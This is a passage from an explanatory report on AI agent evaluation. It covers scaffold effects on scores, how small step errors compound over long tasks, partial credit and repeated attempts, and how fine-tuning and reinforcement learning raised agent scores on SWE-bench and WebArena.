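Large differences between scaffolds persisted with much stronger models. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran many of the same models in two scaffolds. On 50 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified, it compared SWE-agent with a general-purpose scaffold. On the public GAIA questions, it compared the general-purpose scaffold with Open Deep Research, a research agent from Hugging Face. The table shows some of the results.

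| Model | Bug fixing, SWE-agent | Bug fixing, general scaffold | GAIA, Open Deep Research | GAIA, general scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 44% | 2% | 50.3% | 49.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50% | 26% | 37.0% | 56.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 50% | 34% | 57.6% | 30.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24% | 2% | 19.4% | 32.7% |

GPT-4.1 resolved 22 of the 50 bug-fixing tasks in one scaffold and 1 in the other. This relative difference was larger than GPT-4 Turbo's between retrieval and SWE-agent, but GPT-4.1's two GAIA scores were almost equal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored higher on GAIA in one scaffold and Claude Opus 4 in the other, so no single scaffold was best for every model.

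Interactions of this kind also appeared in a test on live websites. GPT-5 scored 42 percent with SeeAct, a scaffold that works from screenshots, and 32 percent with Browser-Use, which controls a browser through code. Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly better with Browser-Use, scoring 40 percent, versus 37 percent with SeeAct.

Some of the lowest scores probably reflect software faults more than poor design. OpenAI's o3 resolved 46 percent of the 50 bug-fixing tasks in SWE-agent but none in the general-purpose scaffold, where the run cost $586. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* warns that a scaffold can fail without an error message and make a model look weaker than it is. It also examined the logs for three other suites and found an obstacle, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in roughly 40 percent of the failed tasks.

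### The minimal agent on the SWE-bench site

The leading entries on the SWE-bench site ranged from simple loops to systems that made several attempts and reviewed them, which made it hard to tell how much of a score was due to the model. SWE-bench gives this as its reason for adding a ranking in which every model runs in mini-SWE-agent. This program has no special commands for searching or editing. It runs the shell command in the model's reply, returns the output and repeats, and its core is only about 100 lines of code.

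By May 2026, SWE-bench had made this ranking the default view for the Verified tasks. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, also adopted a minimal agent with only a shell, for much the same reason.

In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 resolved 65 percent of the Verified tasks with the simple agent, compared with about 70 percent for most more elaborate agents. In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo had resolved 11 percent of the Lite tasks in a plain shell and 18 percent in SWE-agent. A better scaffold thus increased resolved tasks by 64 percent for the older model but by only about 8 percent for the newer one.

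This is probably because AI companies had by then trained their models to work as agents. A model that can reliably edit files with ordinary shell commands has less need for SWE-agent's special edit command and linter, which had helped GPT-4 Turbo so much.

The decline looks less dramatic when measured by the share of failures eliminated. SWE-agent eliminated about 8 percent of GPT-4 Turbo's failures in the plain shell, reducing them from 89 to 82 percent of tasks. The elaborate agents of 2025 eliminated about 14 percent of Claude Sonnet 4's failures, reducing them from 35 to 30 percent. The two sets of tasks differ, so neither comparison is exact, but a good scaffold could still help with the tasks that were difficult for a strong model.

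A bad scaffold could still lower a model's score far more than a good one could raise it. According to SWE-bench, GPT-5 did about as well as Claude Sonnet 4 in the minimal agent, which puts it near 65 percent. In the general-purpose scaffold of the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, GPT-5 resolved 12 percent of the 50 Verified tasks. Both scaffolds gave it a shell, and the general-purpose one also provided web search, a browser and a file editor, so a lack of tools cannot explain the low score.

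## Long action sequences and all-or-nothing scoring

Even with a good interface, an agent usually has to get many actions right in a row, and the suites of 2023 gave credit only for finished tasks. An agent can therefore choose the right action most of the time and still complete few tasks.

### How small error rates compound

If a task takes *n* steps, and an agent gets each step right with independent probability *p* and can't undo a mistake, its chance of completing the task is *p*ⁿ.

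| Chance of getting each step right | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that gets 90% of steps right finishes about a third of 10-step tasks but only about an eighth of 20-step tasks.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve the formula for length. The success rate falls to *s* after about

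*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

steps. For a success rate of one half, this gives about 7 steps at 90 percent accuracy, 14 at 95 percent and 69 at 99 percent. A modest improvement in step accuracy can thus turn a very low score on long tasks into a respectable one. The formula does not apply directly to the single-pass runs on SWE-bench.

### Step accuracy and task success on Mind2Web

One suite from 2023 reported both step accuracy and whole-task success. Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Mind2Web*, published in June, collected 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites, such as finding a minivan to rent in Brooklyn on certain dates. Paid workers demonstrated each task, in 7.3 actions on average, and the researchers stored copies of the pages. They tested GPT-4 on each step as follows:

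1. A small trained model ranked the buttons, links and fields on the page and kept the ten most likely ones.
2. GPT-4 received the task, parts of the page, and the worker's earlier actions. It chose an item from multiple-choice lists and decided whether to click it, type in it or select an option.
3. A script compared this choice with the worker's. A task counted as completed only if every step matched.

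The table compares the results with the formula for a task of 7.3 steps. Flan-T5 XL is an open Google model that the researchers fine-tuned on about 1,000 Mind2Web tasks. "Familiar" websites appeared in the training tasks.

| Model and test set | Steps right | Tasks completed, by the formula | Tasks actually completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, familiar websites | 36.2% | 0.06% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4, new websites | 30.1% | 0.02% | 2.0% |
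| GPT-4, new subject areas | 26.4% | 0.01% | 2.0% |
| Flan-T5 XL, familiar websites | 52.0% | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| Flan-T5 XL, new websites | 38.9% | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| Flan-T5 XL, new subject areas | 39.6% | 0.1% | 2.9% |

To save money, Deng and colleagues ran GPT-4 on only 50 tasks from each set, so each score of 2.0 percent represents one completed task. The Flan-T5 results are more reliable. On familiar websites, the model completed 13 of 252 tasks, whereas the formula predicts about two.

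The formula correctly predicts that a model with this step accuracy will finish almost no tasks, but its estimate is too low. Recovery from errors can't explain the difference, because GPT-4 always received the worker's correct actions as its history, whatever it had chosen itself, so its mistakes could not affect later steps or be corrected.

Models probably complete more tasks than the formula predicts because tasks differ in length and difficulty. Some are short, and a model that gets 36 percent of steps right would finish 13 percent of two-step tasks. Correct steps also cluster on easier tasks and websites. If a model got 90 percent of steps right on half the tasks and 10 percent on the other half, its average would be 50 percent, and it would complete about 24 percent of seven-step tasks. Applying the formula to that average gives 0.8 percent.

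GAIA allows a looser check of how scores fall as tasks get longer. GPT-4 with plugins answered 30.3 percent of Level 1 questions and 9.7 percent of Level 2 questions, which take roughly twice as many steps. If every step had the same independent chance of success, doubling the steps would square the success rate, giving 9.2 percent at Level 2. The close match may be a coincidence, since Level 2 questions also require more tools, and for GPT-4 alone the same rule predicts 0.8 percent instead of the actual 2.6.

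Faults in a test also compound over many steps. The ranking model's top 50 items included the right one only 85 to 89 percent of the time. If those misses were independent, an agent that always chose correctly from the 50 would complete 31 to 42 percent of average-length tasks. GPT-4 saw only the top ten, which would lower its limit further.

The grader could also reject correct steps that differed from the worker's. *ScribeAgent* (2024) describes an agent that clicked on a text box before typing, where the correct step in Mind2Web was to type immediately. If the grader wrongly rejected 5 percent of steps, a perfect agent would fail almost a third of the tasks. WebArena largely avoided this problem by checking the outcome.

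### Whether the models of 2023 corrected their mistakes

The main objection to the formula is that a real agent can often notice a mistake and undo it. If it repairs a share *r* of its errors, the effective chance of getting through a step rises to

*p* + (1 − *p*)*r*

If an agent gets each step right 90 percent of the time and repairs half of its errors, its effective success rate per step is 95 percent, and its success rate on 10-step tasks rises from 35 to 60 percent.

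*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) recorded how runs ended for 27 models in eight environments, including a database, an online shop and a simulated home.

| How the run ended | Commercial models | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| Normally, with a right or wrong result | 61.5% | 39.1% |
| At the step limit, or after many repeated replies | 24.9% | 36.9% |
| With a reply in the wrong format | 6.0% | 10.4% |
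| With an action that was not allowed | 4.6% | 13.6% |
| With a history too long for the model | 3.0% | 0.0% |

Agents most often failed by reaching the step limit. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign of weak reasoning over many turns, though an agent that made slow but steady progress would be counted the same way.

Some of the other runs ended as they did partly because of the test's rules. In the database environment, 53 percent of all runs ended with a format error, and the model was not allowed to retry. A mistake it might easily have corrected therefore ended the run, as assumed in the formula.

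One household task was to put a clean bar of soap on a countertop. GPT-4 searched four cabinets, two sinks and the toilet, then declared that the room had no soap. The environment returned a message that nothing had happened. GPT-4 looked again, found the soap on the countertop, washed it and put it back. On WebArena, the same declaration would have ended the run as a failure, without a chance to recover.

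GPT-3.5 failed the same task. It opened the first cabinet, found a cloth and closed the cabinet. It then tried to examine the second cabinet without walking to it, and the environment returned the state of the first. GPT-3.5 output an apology and repeated almost the same actions until the run ended.

Claude 2 did better on a database question. Its first query failed because a column name contained spaces. It corrected the name and got another error about the table name. It corrected that too, and the third query worked. In both successful runs, the environment's replies showed that something was wrong.

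But GPT-4 also often failed by repeating itself, as when it kept refilling the search box on WebArena. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the evaluation group METR read 31 failed runs of GPT-4 Turbo. In more than a third, the model kept repeating actions that had already failed, and in about a quarter it abandoned the task too early. Of 32 failed runs by o1, a reasoning model from 2024, only 2 failed because of repetition, while half failed because the model gave up early. These samples exclude successful runs, so they don't show how often either model recovered.

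### Credit for unfinished tasks

All-or-nothing scoring gives an agent that fails at the last step the same zero as one that fails at the first. *AgentBoard* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how far agents got through tasks in nine environments, including a version of WebArena.

AgentBoard divides many tasks into subgoals. To put a clean egg in a microwave, an agent has to open the fridge, take out the egg, wash it and put it in the microwave. An agent that stops after washing the egg gets a progress rate of 75 percent. In other environments, a script measures how closely the current state matches the goal. Either way, the score records the best point the agent reached, even if it later undid its own work. Four of the researchers rated sample runs without seeing the automatic scores, and their ratings had a correlation above 0.95 with those scores for every type of task they checked.

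| Model | Tasks completed | Progress rate | Progress expected from compounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 47.9% | 70.0% | 64% |
| Claude 2 | 26.2% | 48.9% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.7% | 41.4% | 40% |

The last column is a rough calculation based on the assumption that every task has four subgoals in a fixed order and that an agent achieves each with the same probability *q*. The success rate is then *q*⁴, and the average progress is (*q* + *q*² + *q*³ + *q*⁴)/4. With six subgoals, the estimates would be 67, 49 and 43 percent.

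The actual progress rates are close to these estimates. Progress rates are much higher than success rates mainly because they give credit for the early steps in the chain, so they are not evidence that the models could have completed many more tasks.

Longer tasks also lowered the success rate more than the progress rate. Ma and colleagues classed tasks as easy or hard by the number of subgoals or conditions. From easy to hard tasks, GPT-4's progress rate fell from 79 to 63 percent, while its success rate fell from 66 to 34 percent.

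Partial credit is most useful for comparing models that rarely finish. In the WebArena environment, Claude 2's average progress rate was close to GPT-4's (36.4 versus 39.4 percent), but it completed far fewer tasks (8.6 versus 15.1 percent). Progress in WebArena tended to peak early and then stall, whereas in the household environment both models kept advancing over 30 steps. Partial credit would have changed scores less on SWE-bench, where few of Claude 2's patches were nearly correct.

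A high progress rate can also mean little, because a product that matches most of the description may still not be the one the customer wanted. Mistral-7b, a small open model, reached a progress rate of 68 percent in the online shop but bought the right product in only 14 percent of tasks.

### Repeated attempts

Another way to look for hidden ability is to let the model try again from the beginning. If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability *q*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

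1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ

A model with a 5 percent chance of succeeding on each attempt has a 40 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and a 92 percent chance in 50.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, tried this on SWE-bench Lite with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model from 2024, in a scaffold that let it search and edit code. They ran each task up to 250 times. If *C* of *N* runs succeed, the chance that a random selection of *k* runs includes at least one success is

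1 − (*N* − *C* choose *k*) / (*N* choose *k*)

The chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, averaged over all tasks, is known as pass@*k* or coverage. It was 15.9 percent for one attempt, about 30 percent for five and 56 percent for 250.

The tasks differed in difficulty for the model, as on Mind2Web. It failed all 250 attempts on 44 percent of them and solved some others only occasionally. If every task had had the same 15.9 percent chance of being solved on each attempt, five attempts would have solved 58 percent of them, and 250 would have solved practically all.

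Five attempts with the DeepSeek model also beat single attempts with stronger models in the same scaffold. GPT-4o solved 24.0 percent of the tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 26.7 percent, at about four to five times the total cost of the five DeepSeek attempts. A ranking based on one attempt may therefore reverse when a cheaper model gets several attempts.

However, the figure of 56 percent depends on SWE-bench's hidden tests to identify a correct patch. A programmer with a new bug has no such tests and would not know which of the 250 patches to use. Repeated sampling shows usable ability only if someone can pick out the right attempt. Otherwise even guessing scores well, since a program that picks at random among four answers has a 94 percent chance of being right at least once in ten tries.

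Brown and colleagues showed how large the gap between producing a correct answer and selecting it can be on 128 competition-style math problems. With 100 attempts per problem, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, produced at least one correct answer to 82.9 percent of them, and with 10,000 attempts to 98.4 percent. The researchers then selected one answer per problem automatically, either by taking the most common one or by using a model that scores answers. The best of these methods selected a correct answer for 40.5 percent of the problems with 100 attempts and only 41.4 percent with 10,000.

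Tests are also imperfect. On 11.3 percent of the Lite tasks, the same patch could pass the tests in one run and fail them in another, so a model with many attempts has more chances to pass by luck. The results were similar without these tasks.

A checker can be useful without access to the hidden tests. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to judge the steps in an agent's run and used it to choose among several runs. This raised the success rate from 75.6 to 78.0 percent on SWE-bench tasks and from 81.8 to 90.2 percent on Terminal-Bench, a suite of command-line tasks.

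It also matters whether failed attempts have consequences. A programmer can throw away a bad patch, but an agent that orders four wrong chairs before the right one has not done what the user asked.

### Whether errors lead to more errors

The compounding formula assumes that a mistake does not make later steps harder, but studies of newer agents suggest that it often does. In 2,518 runs on software, command-line and scientific tasks, Rahman and colleagues found that agents solved the task in only 30.5 percent of runs that contained a mistake. In the software and command-line runs, a step was roughly 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous step had been wrong.

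Whether agents recovered from mistakes depended on feedback from the environment. Agents that fixed software often overlooked their mistakes but recovered because errors showed up when they ran the code. Agents on command-line tasks noticed more of their mistakes but had less feedback and often stayed stuck.

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) found a similar decline on artificial tasks with nine mostly older or smaller models. Average step accuracy in long runs fell from 58 percent in the first third to 44 percent in the last. In one task, the agent had to follow a chain of hidden links, inspecting them one at a time. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, succeeded 87 percent of the time with 8 links and 13 percent with 16. If the chance of success at each link had stayed constant, doubling the number of links would have lowered the success rate only to 76 percent, the square of 87 percent.

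These observations don't prove that one error causes the next. Difficult tasks produce more errors throughout, so errors would cluster even if none affected later steps.

The same problem affects attempts to infer the risk of failure from success rates on tasks of different lengths. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that the risk is roughly constant for each minute a person would need to do the task. Ord later concluded that it falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that such data cannot show whether the risk is constant or falling. Even if every task has a constant risk, a mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the risk appear to fall, because the long tasks that agents complete are mostly the easy ones.

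Zhao proposes running the same tasks twice. If the risk is constant, succeeding in two separate runs is as likely as succeeding once on a task twice as long. In part of METR's data, two successes were more common than one success on a task twice as long, which suggests a rising risk. But the result depends on several assumptions, and human time may be a poor measure of difficulty. Zhao calls for experiments that run the same task at several lengths. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) introduces a similar suite, with families of tasks that require more and more steps.

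Sinha and colleagues tested the effect of past errors directly. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and most of the models almost always got the first step right. Even so, Qwen3-32B, the best model in the first experiment, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

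The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with a mix of right and wrong ones. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, though the task was otherwise the same. The largest models were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was fully correct, so its length alone could not explain their errors. The likely cause is that language models learn to continue a text the way it began, including its mistakes.

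The models were more accurate when shown only the most recent turns, because they needed only the last total. In Mittal's experiments, however, cutting the history made performance decline faster. SWE-agent did better with the last five results than with all of them, so a shorter history probably helps only if it still contains what the agent needs.

Past errors did not affect Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Past errors still affected models without this training, even when they were prompted to reason step by step. GPT-4 and Claude 2 also lacked this training, so they may well have had the same weakness, but Sinha and colleagues did not test them.

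It is also unclear how much this weakness matters in realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed agent runs from another study and judged that about 20 percent of the failures on GAIA resembled this weakness, compared with 33 percent in an online shop and 48 percent in a simulated home. These estimates are rough because it is often hard to tell which step in a run was wrong.

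## Training models to act

The models of 2023 had learned from text and chat and, as far as anyone has disclosed, had little practice at completing tasks that take many actions. Later experiments gave open models this practice, and some scores rose from under 10 percent to over 40. The training may have brought out an ability the models nearly had or created one they lacked, and how to interpret the first scores depends on which it did.

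### Chat training and agent tasks

An agent has to write commands in an exact format, adjust when a command returns an error, keep going for dozens of turns without a user prompting it, and recognize when it has finished. Chat requires little of this, because the model's turn ends after one reply and it can ask the user what to do when it is unsure.

Text from the internet offers few examples of how to act, because it mostly records finished work. A public repository contains the final fix for a bug but not the searches, failed edits and test runs that led to it. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* that SWE-bench's own training set has this limitation. Its roughly 19,000 solutions come without the steps behind them or a working installation for running the tests. SWE-Llama learned from finished patches of this kind,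 so it had no practice at acting.

Open models made many elementary errors as agents. *AgentTuning* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that Llama 2 chat, Meta's open chat model, often repeated itself or chose invalid actions. When one of its function calls returned an error, it told the user to implement the function, which might be acceptable in a chat but ends an agent's run. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open programming model from 2024, repeated the same action three times in a row in 29 percent of its runs on SWE-bench Verified.

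GPT-4 made fewer of these errors than Llama 2 in Zeng and colleagues' comparison, so training that mainly removes them would probably have helped GPT-4 less than it helped the open models.

### Imitating successful runs

The simplest way to train an agent is to collect runs, discard the failures, and fine-tune the model to produce the actions in the successful ones. For AgentTuning, Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4 and, for some web tasks, GPT-3.5 attempt six kinds of task. They kept 1,866 runs, nearly all complete successes, and combined them with ordinary chat conversations, which made up four fifths of the training mix.

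The table shows scores out of 100 for the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters (another name for weights).

| Task | In the training runs? | Llama 2 70B | After training | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | yes | 6.0 | 86.0 | 78.0 |
| Databases | yes | 9.3 | 37.7 | 33.7 |
| Simple computer tasks (MiniWoB++) | no | 0.7 | 60.7 | 69.4 |
| Science experiments (SciWorld) | no | 7.9 | 20.8 | 36.4 |
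| Questions about Wikipedia (HotpotQA) | no | 37.5 | 41.6 | 52.1 |
| WebArena | no | 0.6 | 3.8 | 6.3 |

The gains were largest on familiar kinds of task, but the model also improved on all four unfamiliar ones shown here. On MiniWoB++, the untrained 70B model scored 0.7 while the untrained 13B model scored 19.6, so the 70B model's low score probably reflects badly formatted or refused answers more than an inability to do the tasks.

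The sixfold increase on WebArena is less impressive than it sounds. A score of 3.8 percent is about 31 tasks, and an agent that always answered "N/A" would complete 36.

The chat conversations also account for some of the improvement. When Zeng and colleagues trained the 70B model only on conversations, its combined score on the unfamiliar tasks rose from 0.51 to 0.98. Training it on both conversations and agent runs raised the score to 1.40. For the two smaller models, conversations alone worked about as well as the full mixture, and training on agent runs alone made them worse at unfamiliar tasks.

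SWE-Gym applied the same method to bug fixing. Pan and colleagues built 2,438 tasks from 11 repositories, each with a working installation and tests. This took about 200 hours of human work. They collected 491 successful runs by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaging 19 turns, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on them. The model's score rose from 7.0 to 20.6 percent on SWE-bench Verified (from 35 to 103 tasks) and from 3.0 to 15.3 percent on SWE-bench Lite.

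These runs used OpenHands, a scaffold that lets the model plan its own work. The researchers also tried MoatlessTools, which has the model follow a fixed workflow. With MoatlessTools, the untrained model scored 19.0 percent on Lite, more than the trained model scored with OpenHands. Training that model on its own successful runs added only 0.7 points, or two tasks. So the model could already fix a fair number of these bugs before training, and the 491 runs probably taught it mostly to plan its own work.

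Training also helps little if the scaffold prevents the model from using what it has learned. In *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver*, Ma, An and colleagues (2024) trained two models of about 7 billion parameters on 80,260 examples of finding and editing faulty code, then tested them on SWE-bench Verified with two methods.

| Model | Files chosen by BM25, before and after training | Model finds the code in stages, before and after training |
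|---|---|---|
| Deepseek-Coder | 0.8% → 2.6% | 1.8% → 6.6% |
| CodeQwen | 1.4% → 2.0% | 0.8% → 7.2% |

With BM25 retrieval, the prompts contained only about a quarter of the files that needed editing, before and after training. The original SWE-bench runs used a similar retrieval method, so better training alone would probably not have raised those scores much.

### How reinforcement learning works

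Imitation limits a model to examples that someone has already collected. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own examples by trial and error. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, used it to train Qwen2.5-72B, a general open model, to fix bugs. They repeated this cycle over thousands of tasks:

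1. **Attempt.** The model tries the same task ten times. The runs differ because it chooses its words partly at random.
2. **Check.** A script runs the project's tests on each patch.
3. **Reward.** A run earns 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail, minus a penalty if it took too many steps.
4. **Update.** The training program changes the model's weights so that the actions in better-than-average runs become more likely and those in worse runs less likely.

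To decide how strongly to reinforce run *i*, the program compares its reward *R*ᵢ with the average for the group:

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

If two of the ten runs succeed and none incurs a penalty, the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4. Each success gets a value of +2 and each failure −0.5. Every action in a run gets the same value, so even a sensible search gets −0.5 if the run fails. Over many runs, such errors tend to average out.

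If all ten runs fail with the same reward, the program learns nothing from them. This happens about 90 percent of the time on a task that the model solves once in a hundred tries. The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds occasionally.

For this reason, the researchers usually began by training the model to imitate example runs. Golubev and colleagues used only the model's own successes. They ran the untrained model ten times on each of 7,249 tasks and fine-tuned it on the 6,548 successful runs they collected, leaving out any turn with a badly formatted command. Such commands had been the main cause of its low initial score.

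*WebRL* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) and *WebAgent-R1* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2025) also trained agents on WebArena's websites. Both started with human demonstrations and continued with reinforcement learning. They tested their agents on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 checked tasks from the original suite.

| Experiment | Model | Test | Untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
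|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | WebArena-Lite | 4.8% | 20.6% | 42.4% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | WebArena-Lite | 12.7% | 23.0% | 49.1% |
| Wei and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | WebArena-Lite | 8.5% | 20.6% | 44.8% |
| Wei and colleagues | Qwen2.5 3B | WebArena-Lite | 6.1% | 20.0% | 33.9% |
| Golubev and colleagues | Qwen2.5 72B | SWE-bench Verified | 11.4% | 20.5% | 39.0% |

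GPT-4 Turbo scored 17.6 percent on WebArena-Lite with a simple prompt. After training, models with 3 and 8 billion parameters scored about twice as high or higher. Low scores on such tasks therefore do not show that a model is too small to do them.

Qi and colleagues had too few training tasks, so in each round they generated variations on the tasks the agent had just failed. They kept only those that looked neither impossible nor too easy. Since the new tasks had no grading script, a second trained model judged whether each run had succeeded. It was right about 80 percent of the time, which was accurate enough for reinforcement learning to work.

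Reinforcement learning also reduced the repetition common in earlier agents. After imitation alone, the agent often kept scrolling down a page without making progress. After reinforcement learning, when a map search for pharmacies within a 20-minute walk of a university found nothing useful, the agent dropped the walking time and searched again.

Wei and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on the 3B model without demonstrations. Its score fell slightly from 6.1 percent. They suggest that the model wrote so many incomplete commands that it almost never earned a reward.

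### How similar the training and test tasks were

The web agents were trained and tested on the same websites. Wei and colleagues trained on the 647 WebArena tasks outside the test set, and *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025) uses the same split. Since many WebArena tasks share a template, many test tasks probably closely resembled a training task.

The tasks generated for WebRL were also close to the original suite. Several required the agent to fetch figures from the shop's best-seller report, which GPT-4 had overlooked in 2023. An agent that has practiced with the report knows where to look, but this would help little on another company's website.

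An agent can also learn a website without changes to its model. In *WebATLAS* (Cheng, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), an agent explored the sites before the test and stored notes on what each action did and on rules such as the accepted date format. It scored 63 percent on WebArena-Lite with no fine-tuning for these sites, well above the trained agents in the table. The agent also used a planner and simulated the results of its actions, and its model may already have had general agent training from its developer. Still, the result suggests that part of what the web agents gained from training was knowledge of four or five particular websites.

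The bug-fixing experiments kept training and test tasks further apart. SWE-Gym's 11 repositories do not overlap with SWE-bench's. Golubev and colleagues also tested their model on newer tasks that were not in its training set, from the May and June editions of the SWE-rebench suite. Its score rose from 14.5 to 35.0 percent on the May tasks and from 14.6 to 31.7 percent on June's, so it had not simply memorized fixes. But like the training tasks, these were reported issues in Python projects with automatic tests.

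### Gains measured in training compute

A gain of 10 points on one suite is hard to compare with a gain of 10 points on another. In December 2023, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed expressing such gains as training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Suppose a model trained with compute *C* reaches a certain score after an improvement such as fine-tuning or a new tool. If a model without the improvement would need compute *C*′ to reach the same score, then

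compute-equivalent gain = *C*′ / *C*

"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" used published results to estimate how many times more training compute would be needed to match the improvement from each technique. For most of the techniques it reviewed, the answer was more than 5 times, and for some it was more than 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. OpenAI, for example, fine-tuned GPT-3 to answer questions with a web browser, using about 6,200 human demonstrations. This used about 0.01 percent of GPT-3's training compute and improved its answers by the same amount as training with 13 times the compute would have.

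The gain also depends on the task. Toolformer, a model that Meta trained to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, gained more than 20 points on some tests of facts and mathematics but none on translation.

In WebRL, an 8B model scored 42.4 percent after WebRL training, while a 70B model without that training scored 12.7 percent. If both models were pretrained on about the same amount of text, the 70B model used about nine times as much compute, so WebRL training raised the 8B model's score more than a ninefold increase in pretraining compute would have.

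For models without agent training, nine times the compute raised the score by only 7.9 points, from 4.8 to 12.7 percent. If each further ninefold increase added the same amount, such a model would need about 30,000 times the compute of the 8B model to reach 42.4 percent. A more exact figure would mean little, because the ratio mostly reflects how little extra general training helped on this task.

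Davidson and colleagues warn of this problem, which is particularly serious for agents. If a plain model cannot perform a task because it has no browser or way to run code, no amount of extra compute would let it match the improved system. They therefore gave no estimate for most agent scaffolds. Their figures also come from papers by researchers who may have chosen tests that favored their own methods.

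The comparison does show that fine-tuning costs much less than the original training. Davidson and colleagues expected later improvements to make models such as GPT-4 significantly more capable in some areas. They recommended treating the results of tests for dangerous abilities as lower bounds and leaving a margin for later gains.

### Whether training revealed or created the ability

Zeng and colleagues suspected that Llama 2 already had the ability to act as an agent and that their training had activated it. On this view, a few hundred or a few thousand examples are too few to teach a model programming or planning, so most of the skill must come from the original training. The 491 runs in SWE-Gym contain about 9 million tokens, while models of that generation were originally trained on trillions. If so, a model with a low first score would already have most of the skill and need only a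 little more training to use it.

The alternative view is that training creates the ability. A model that knows how to program may still be unable to notice a failed command, change its plan or decide when to stop. If this view is right, the first score accurately measured what the model could do before that training.

Even a small set of runs by a stronger model may contain strategies that a weaker model would never have found, so a gain from training on them doesn't show that the weaker model already had the ability. Training on a model's own successes is more informative, since it adds no solutions that the model could not already produce. This method alone raised Qwen2.5-72B from 11.4 to 20.5 percent. At least that part of the gain seems to come from an ability that the model already had but used unreliably.

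But self-training does not always work. When Pan and colleagues added 868 of their trained model's own successes to the 491 runs and trained again, its score on Lite fell from 15.3 to 8.7 percent. They suspected that they needed a better training method or a stronger model.

Another test is whether the untrained model can solve the same tasks given more attempts. Golubev and colleagues measured both the success rate on single attempts and the share of tasks solved at least once in ten attempts.

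| Test | Untrained, one attempt | Untrained, best of ten | Trained, one attempt | Trained, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 11.4% | 31.0% | 39.0% | 58.4% |
| SWE-rebench, May | 14.5% | 40.0% | 35.0% | 52.5% |
| SWE-rebench, June | 14.6% | 36.6% | 31.7% | 53.7% |

On Verified, the trained model solved 39 percent of the tasks in a single attempt, while the untrained model solved 31 percent within ten attempts. Some of the gain therefore came from tasks that the untrained model had failed ten times. On the newer tasks, the trained model's single-attempt score stayed below the untrained model's ten-attempt score, so greater reliability on tasks the untrained model could already solve sometimes could explain the whole gain. Each set has only about 40 tasks.

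Ten failures also do not prove that a model could not do a task, because rare successes may take more attempts. A better experiment would give the trained and untrained versions hundreds of attempts at each task. If the untrained model eventually solved nearly everything the trained one could, training would mainly have made rare successes common. A large remaining gap would be strong evidence that training had added new ability.

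In practice the two can be hard to separate. Reinforcement learning starts from tasks the model occasionally solves, but each update changes which tasks those are, giving the model new successes to learn from. After many rounds, the model may solve tasks that the original model would almost never have solved.

Transfer to unfamiliar tasks would also help decide between the two views. If the original model already had a general ability to act, practice on one kind of task should improve many others. The AgentTuning results partly support this, but about half of the 70B model's gain on unfamiliar tasks came with training on chat conversations alone. The WebArena experiments cannot settle the question because their models were trained and tested on the same sites.

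When Wei and colleagues prompted models to write out their thinking before each action, the score of OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, rose from 15.9 to 36.9 percent on WebArena-Lite. The 3B Qwen model's score rose only from 3.2 to 6.1 percent with this prompt, but reached 33.9 percent after training. The prompt therefore brought out much of o4-mini's ability without further training, but could not bring out whatever ability the small model had.

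None of these experiments trained GPT-4 or Claude 2. Suitable training tasks were also scarce in 2023. Pan and colleagues describe SWE-Gym, from December 2024, as the first public training environment to combine real repository tasks with working installations and tests. According to *SWE-MILE* (2026), the later SWE-smith project increased the supply to tens of thousands of tasks by automatically inserting bugs into real code. *R2E-Gym* (2025) reached 51 percent on SWE-bench Verified with open models, using synthetic training tasks and a system for choosing among several attempts.

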